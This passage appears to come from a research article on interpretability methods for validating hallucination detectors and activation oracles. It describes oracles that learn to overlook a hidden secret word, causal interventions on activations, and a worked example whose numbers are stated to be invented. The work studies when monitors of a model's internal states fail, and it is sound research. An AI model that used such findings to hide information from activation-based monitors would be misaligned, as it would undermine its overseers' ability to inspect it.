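Training can even teach an oracle to overlook the information it is meant to find. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned models to play a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, such as "leaf", without saying it. They then trained oracles on different models' activations, with the same questions and answers for every oracle. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it in 71%, and those trained on a model with the same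 word named it in only 35%. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it. These oracles may have learned to ignore the word because it was present throughout training and never helped answer a question.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to reconstruct the original text from an activation without seeing any question, and another to answer questions from the reconstruction alone. A researcher can then see whether the first model failed to recover a detail or the second failed to use it. Zhao and colleagues point out that the first model may fail to reconstruct information that the activation contains. Its training also rewards recovering the input text, so a good reconstruction doesn't reveal a state that the text leaves out, such as whether the model that produced the activation was guessing.

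### Altering a feature of the base model

None of these tests establishes that the detector uses the base model's signal. To show that it does, a researcher has to change the signal and check whether the detector's score also changes. None of the hallucination-detector studies described so far did this.

Minder and colleagues used a method that could be adapted. They ran a fine-tuned model and its original side by side and replaced the fine-tuned activation along one direction with the original's value:

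$$\tilde h = P\,h_{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h_{\text{tuned}}$$

Here *P* keeps only the part of an activation that lies along the chosen direction, and *I* − *P* keeps the rest. Replacing the trace of the fine-tuning this way made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning text. As a comparison, replacing directions taken from differences between pairs of the model's own activations had almost no effect in two of the models. Purely random directions were avoided because a model may hardly use them, which would make any other intervention look important.

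With a linear detection head, the score depends only on *w* · *h*, so replacing the activation along *w* at the head's own layer gives the same score as switching the adapter off. To learn more, the researcher has to intervene earlier, for instance by raising *r* at layer 20 as described before. If the adapter acts only above layer 20, she can also set *r* at that layer to its average value in both models and measure how well the frozen probe and the trained detector then perform. The trained detector should lose its advantage over the frozen probe if the adapter sharpened *r*, but keep it if the adapter added something unrelated to *r*.

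Switching off the adapter in only some layers shows which layers its effect depends on. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this in the oracles that failed to identify their own secret word. Removing the adapter's changes from layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word's probability, while removing them from the earliest layers didn't help. In a hallucination detector, the adapter is more likely to be carrying *r* forward if it matters mainly in the layers where *r* fades in the base model, but it may be marking particular people if it matters mainly in the layers that first process names.

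A detector can depend causally on the base model's representations and still read a feature that training added. The detector that learned the forty families would stop working if someone removed the base model's representation of their names, even though training added the feature it reads. The effect of an intervention can also understate the detector's dependence on a representation, if other features carry the same information, or overstate it, if the intervention disrupts the model's computation generally.

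### A worked validation

Suppose a researcher trains a hallucination detector into a model with 80 layers. The detector consists of a head that reads layer 60 and an adapter that acts only on layers 21 to 60, so the activations at layer 20 are identical with and without the adapter. She tests the detector on birth years of people who weren't in the training data. All the numbers in this example are invented.

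| Measurement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe, layer 60 | 0.80 |
| Trained detector | 0.90 |
| Trained head with the adapter off | 0.75 |
| Frozen linear probe, layer 20 | 0.87 |
| Detector trained on labels shuffled among equally obscure people | 0.70 |
| Text-only reader from another model family | 0.77 |
| Frozen probe at layer 60, with *r* set to its average | 0.72 |
| Trained detector, with *r* set to its average | 0.76 |
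| Trained detector, with a comparison direction set to its average | 0.89 |

The frozen probe at layer 60 misses information that the base model has, since a probe at layer 20 does much better, with a separation (*d'*) of 1.59 compared with 1.19. The trained detector reaches 1.81, so about 65% of the adapter's gain over the layer-60 probe was already available to a linear probe at layer 20. The head's AUC of 0.75 with the adapter off suggests that the adapter didn't move the signal to an entirely new direction.

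Setting *r* to its average tests whether the detector uses this information. With *r* held at its average, the separation is 0.82 for the frozen probe and 1.00 for the detector. The adapter's advantage over the frozen probe falls from 0.62 to 0.18, so about 72% of it depends on *r*. Doing the same to the comparison direction makes little difference, so the drop isn't due to general disruption.

The other 28% of the gain doesn't depend on *r*. Without *r*, the detector scores 0.76, about the same as the text-only reader, so it may be judging whether the text looks plausible. It does better than the detector trained on shuffled labels, so obscurity alone is unlikely to explain its score. The adapter may have learned this judgment from the labels or made an existing one easier to read. The researcher could test this by fitting probes for plausibility at several layers of the base model after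 removing *r*.

She also finds that the detector learned 45 bits from its labels, measured by excess description length. With the same training settings, a detector of whether someone is an athlete learned 35 bits, and one that had to recognize an arbitrary list of people learned 400. On the 1,000 invented people, the detector separates guessed from recalled years with an AUC of 0.84. The low bit count is evidence against a long list of memorized names, and the result on invented people makes it unlikely that the detector responds only to obscurity. The detector is best described as a memory signal that training sharpened, plus a smaller part of uncertain origin.

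The next table gives the results that each explanation predicts if it alone applies, assuming that the installed feature is a rule about the text.

| Test | Elicited | Sharpened | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning cost | Low | Usually low | High for an arbitrary list, low for a simple rule |
| Trained head, adapter off | Almost as good | Worse, possibly at chance | Near chance |
| Fresh probes on the base model | As good at the head's layer | Worse there, better at another layer or with a nonlinear probe | Near chance at every layer |
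| Weight change, compared with shuffled labels | Small | Small or moderate | Similar for an arbitrary list |
| Planted facts | Score follows recall | Score follows recall | Score ignores recall |
| Text-only reader from another model | Does worse if the state is private | Does worse if the state is private | Does as well if it can learn the rule |
| Removing the base signal | Detector and frozen probe fall together | Adapter's advantage disappears | Adapter's advantage remains |

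Several patterns of results are ambiguous. If only a nonlinear probe can find the signal in the base model, whether the knowledge was already present depends on which predictors are allowed, as in the example with *u* and *v*. If every probe fails, the feature may be new, or the probes may have had too little data. If the detector is easy to learn and a text-only reader does equally well, the model may have learned a simple rule from the labels, or the base model may already have had an obscurity signal. If removing *r* lowers the score only partly, the detector may combine several signals, or the model may hold a second copy of *r* that the intervention missed.

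A detector that predicts the annotator's verdict, like the human simulator described earlier, can also match most of the "elicited" column. To distinguish it from a detector of guessing, the researcher needs people whose birth years the model recalls correctly but a web search can't confirm. The verdict predictor should flag the model's answers about these people, and the detector of guessing should not.
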